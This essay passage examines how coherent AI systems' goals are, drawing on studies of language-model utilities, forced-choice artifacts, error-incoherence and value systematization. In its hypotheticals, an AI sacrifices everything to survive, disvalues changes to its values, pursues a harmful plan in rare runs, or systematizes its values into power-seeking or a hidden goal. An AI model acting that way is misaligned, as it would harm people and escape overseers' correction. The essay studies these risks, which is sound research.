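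Commenters on Thornley's post replied that he was attacking a position almost nobody holds. One pointed out that a very powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in "one tiny thing" that never comes up. Such an AI would have no exact utility function but would be just as dangerous. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function pursues a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He seems right that no theorem establishes this, but the commenter also seems right that approximate coherence is enough for most of the worrying predictions, so it matters what "approximate" means here.

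### Rare incoherence and who finds it

Consider an agent that ranks its options consistently in 99.9 percent of situations. In the other 0.1 percent its preferences form a cycle, and each decision it makes there costs it one unit. If it meets situations at random, then

average loss per decision = 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The table shows how this changes when something other than chance selects the situations.

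| What selects the situations | Share with a cycle | Loss over 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1% | 10 |
| An opponent who succeeds one time in ten | 10% | 1,000 |
| An opponent with full control | 100% | 10,000 |

The agent is the same in every row, so evidence that it is coherent on average is not evidence that it is coherent in the worst case.

An opponent can find the cycles without understanding the agent. Trying situations at random gives them a 63 percent chance of finding at least one cycle within 1,000 attempts, and a 99.3 percent chance within 5,000. They can then use that cycle repeatedly until the agent notices and changes. The agent's own planning can also lead it to cases where its preferences go wrong, even if those cases are rare, because an agent that examines thousands of plans and picks the one it rates highest will tend to pick one that it rates too highly.

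In the example, removing the cycle improves average performance by only 0.001 per decision. If removing it makes the agent even slightly worse elsewhere, training that rewards average performance will favour leaving it alone. The pressure is much stronger in situations that are common, high-stakes or open to exploitation by others, so an AI that trades in financial markets would probably become coherent about money long before it became coherent about everything. The force Grace describes is therefore real, but its strength varies between situations. Training can leave a system most incoherent in the unusual situations where people know least about it.

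### Language models and forced choices

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between paired outcomes from a list of 500 that included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

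They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and some random variation around it, with variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. Preferences that form many cycles can't fit this formula well, whatever utilities one chooses.

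Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The chance of finding a cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1 percent in the largest models. An agent that chose by coin toss would produce cycles 25 percent of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are cycles. The utilities that larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes, as the theorem requires.

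This is good evidence that average coherence rises with scale, at least for this kind of question. It doesn't establish worst-case coherence, because there are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, and a rate of 1 percent would leave about 207,000 cycles for an opponent to look for. Many of them probably involve outcomes that the model ranks almost equally, so it would lose little if an opponent exploited them.

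The method also can't test completeness in Thornley's sense, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. Some models always chose "A", or always chose "B", regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference, and treating such answers as a 50–50 preference made the utilities fit better. But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern. To distinguish indifference from a gap, researchers could find two outcomes between which a model shows no preference, such as a kayak and a horse, add ten dollars to one of them, and see whether the model now reliably chooses it.

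Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many options, but a system that maximised this utility function would do it every time. The researchers could predict the utilities from the models' activations with a linear classifier, though this doesn't show that the models' choices depend on that information.

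One of their results suggests that models' preferences may be inconsistent over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum loses value quickly at first and then more slowly, and this pattern was clearer in more capable models. People discount the future in a similar way, and it can make them reverse their choices. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months it must wait. It will take $1,000 now over $1,080 next month, since $1,080 ÷ 1.1 is about $982. But it will prefer $1,080 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because these are worth about $309 and $294 now. Two years later, using the same formula, it will prefer the $1,000. Someone could therefore charge it to swap the $1,000 for the $1,080, and charge it again two years later to swap back. The experiment didn't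 follow any model over time, so whether language models would make such reversals is an open question.

### A neutral option

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* were about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They interpreted this as a bias the model might deny if asked directly.

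An exchange rate as large as ten to one is partly a result of the formula used to calculate it. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted for each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), which grows exponentially with the gap in utility. An error of only 0.7*a* in that gap would double or halve the rate.

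Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result also depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in each pair of 11 countries. When a four-point scale forced it to choose a side, its answers favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. When they added a neutral midpoint to the scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison.

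GPT-4o's forced answers were not random, so something in the network favours some countries when the format requires a choice. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that the original bias was never real. When the format allows a neutral answer, a trained tendency to treat lives equally, or to say that it does, may override the bias. Both the bias and this tendency would be soft constraints in Smolensky's terms. We can't tell from either questionnaire which one would determine the model's actions, such as how it allocates medical supplies.

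The same paper tested five leading models more broadly. In one experiment, the researchers gave them 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the models had to reply with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of countries' average answers. In another experiment, the models judged pairs of job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

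Mazeika and colleagues also varied the format and found that the utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of computer code. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The list of 500 outcomes ranges from an asteroid impact to a gift of ten dollars, and any sensible ranking will put these far apart. Two rankings can therefore be highly correlated even if they differ on many close comparisons, and survey questions about culture are mostly close comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues also required a choice between two options in every variation, so they didn't test what happens when a model can decline to choose.

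Khan and colleagues write that stable preferences may exist in specific circumstances, and that their work doesn't show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. Together, the two papers suggest that a utility function describes these models well when differences are large and the format is fixed, and much less well when differences are small or the format changes. On this reading, the utility function is a description that holds only under some conditions, like "the network checks the nesting" or "it wants the cheese".

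### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to ask what models do when they fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time, while a muddled system should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error into two parts:

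error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows three models that each answer a question four times. The right answer is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
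| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The paper applies versions of this formula to multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

The clearest finding is that a larger share of models' error came from variance when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had about the same accuracy as shorter ones but much higher error-incoherence. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt is already going wrong. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every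 model except Claude Sonnet 4.

In the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

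The "Hot Mess" paper predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's technical measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By that measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model that hardly ever fails is almost entirely incoherent if its variance is 0.001 and its squared bias is nearly zero.

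This matters for safety because a model can have high error-incoherence even if it pursues a harmful plan competently and single-mindedly in some runs. Suppose it does so in one run out of 1,000 and behaves well in the rest. If harm is scored as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.001, the squared bias is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000999, so the error-incoherence is 99.9 percent. In general, if a model fails at a yes-or-no task with probability *p*, its error-incoherence on that task under squared error is 1 − *p*, which is higher when failures are rarer. This effect alone doesn't explain the finding about length, because the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

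In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors said that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that consistency of errors across samples would be a more exact name for what they measured. The version of the paper that uses the term "error-incoherence" reflects this. The author still thought that mostly inconsistent errors would be good news, since many copies of a model can't pursue a goal together over a long period if it differs from one run to the next. That seems right about cooperation between copies, but it is less reassuring if a single run can last for weeks or do permanent harm.

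Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that optimise a fixed quantity are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. The critique's reply is that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training has produced those. The author agreed, and said that almost every useful property takes work. But AI companies are putting a great deal of work into making models complete long tasks, so the rarity of optimisers gives little reason to expect that training won't produce them.

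Another limitation is that the researchers measured bias only on tasks with a known right answer. They acknowledge this and say they don't think the training objectives for these tasks were seriously wrong. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence about how models fall short of well-specified goals than about what models do when training has taught them a different goal.

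### What a rough goal can still do

If a system's goals are approximate, some predictions about it become less reliable, especially those that take a single quantity to an extreme. One such prediction is that an AI with a slight preference for its own survival would sacrifice everything else to increase its chances by a tiny amount. An exact maximiser of survival would do so, but a system governed by many soft constraints might not, because other tendencies become stronger as the sacrifice grows. One also can't extrapolate utilities from a questionnaire to actions on a much larger scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their values had changed, but noted that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

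A system that only approximately pursues a goal isn't necessarily aimless, because even a weak tendency can dominate the outcome of a long process if it persists and the errors cancel out. For example, an agent might try to move right along a line but take 40 percent of its steps in the wrong direction. After 10,000 steps, it will on average be 2,000 steps to the right of where it started, with a standard deviation of only 98. A few steps would show little sign of a goal, but the agent is practically certain to end up far to the right.

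Errors don't always cancel. If each step instead carries a 0.1 percent risk of a mistake that ends the task, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging 32 answers from o4-mini reduced the variance to about 1/32, but they note that an agent in the world often can't take back an action and try again. Success on long tasks therefore depends on whether a system can notice and repair its mistakes, as the Sokoban network usually could.

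A rough goal can also be dangerous without being consistent. One commenter on the critique of *The Hot Mess of AI* argues that the basic case for AI risk doesn't need coherence. People have many projects that don't add up to a single purpose, but they still endanger an ant colony next to a building site, because they are far more capable than the ants and have some opinion about what should happen to the land. The argument must also assume that AI systems will have opinions that conflict with people's interests. Still, even a solid finding of incoherence would undermine only one argument that advanced AI is dangerous.

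Approximate goals can make an AI system harder to rely on. Developers could predict and plan around a coherent system with a known goal. A system that behaves well in 99.9 percent of situations and differently in the rest is less predictable, especially if other people are looking for the exceptions. Persona directions may help reveal some of these shifts as they happen, but a system without a single goal has no single quantity to monitor.

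### Whether values become more systematic

All these measurements describe systems at one moment, and further training or reflection could make their goals less rough. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent that starts with many particular values might come to represent them as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions about kindness, fairness and promises may come to see them all as ways of increasing welfare, and then accept conclusions that conflict with those intuitions.

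Ngo thinks that in this process, simplicity favours replacing many values with one, while what he calls conservatism favours keeping existing values. Both may have counterparts in neural networks. Training tends to favour simple solutions that generalise, as when networks that had memorised sums later learned to add by rotation. But each training step changes the weights only slightly, which tends to preserve what the network has already learned.

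An AI that had learned to value curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might systematise these into a goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued human morality and coordination with other AIs might arrive at benevolence towards other agents. Systematising can therefore improve a system's values or make them worse, and it is hard to predict which. In modular addition, only one general rule fits all the correct sums, but more than one general value can fit the same set of particular values, so two systems with the same behaviour could systematise it differently.

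Values can also become narrower. Ngo gives the example of an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and is then fine-tuned in settings where the only resource is money. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. He expects this "value concretization" to counteract systematization somewhat, and thinks it could discourage an AI from keeping a hidden goal that rarely affects its behavior. He also suspects that AI systems will systematize their values less than people do, because human brains have less capacity and less data, and so need simple principles more.

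All of this is conjecture, which Ngo presents as a framework rather than a result. The closest evidence is that training Claude to give good advice also improved its own conduct, but developers intervened deliberately in that case, and Ngo is concerned with a change that nobody planned. He points out that new situations might trigger such a change. For example, a politician who promised to govern well may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election, so tests during the campaign would not have revealed what the politician would decide.

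Researchers could look for systematization by giving a model equivalent choices in very different contexts, such as a chat, a programming job and a negotiation, at several stages of training. At each stage, they would fit one utility function to all of its answers. If the model's values were becoming more systematic, the function should fit better as training went on, and the answers that changed should mainly be those that didn't fit the simpler value.
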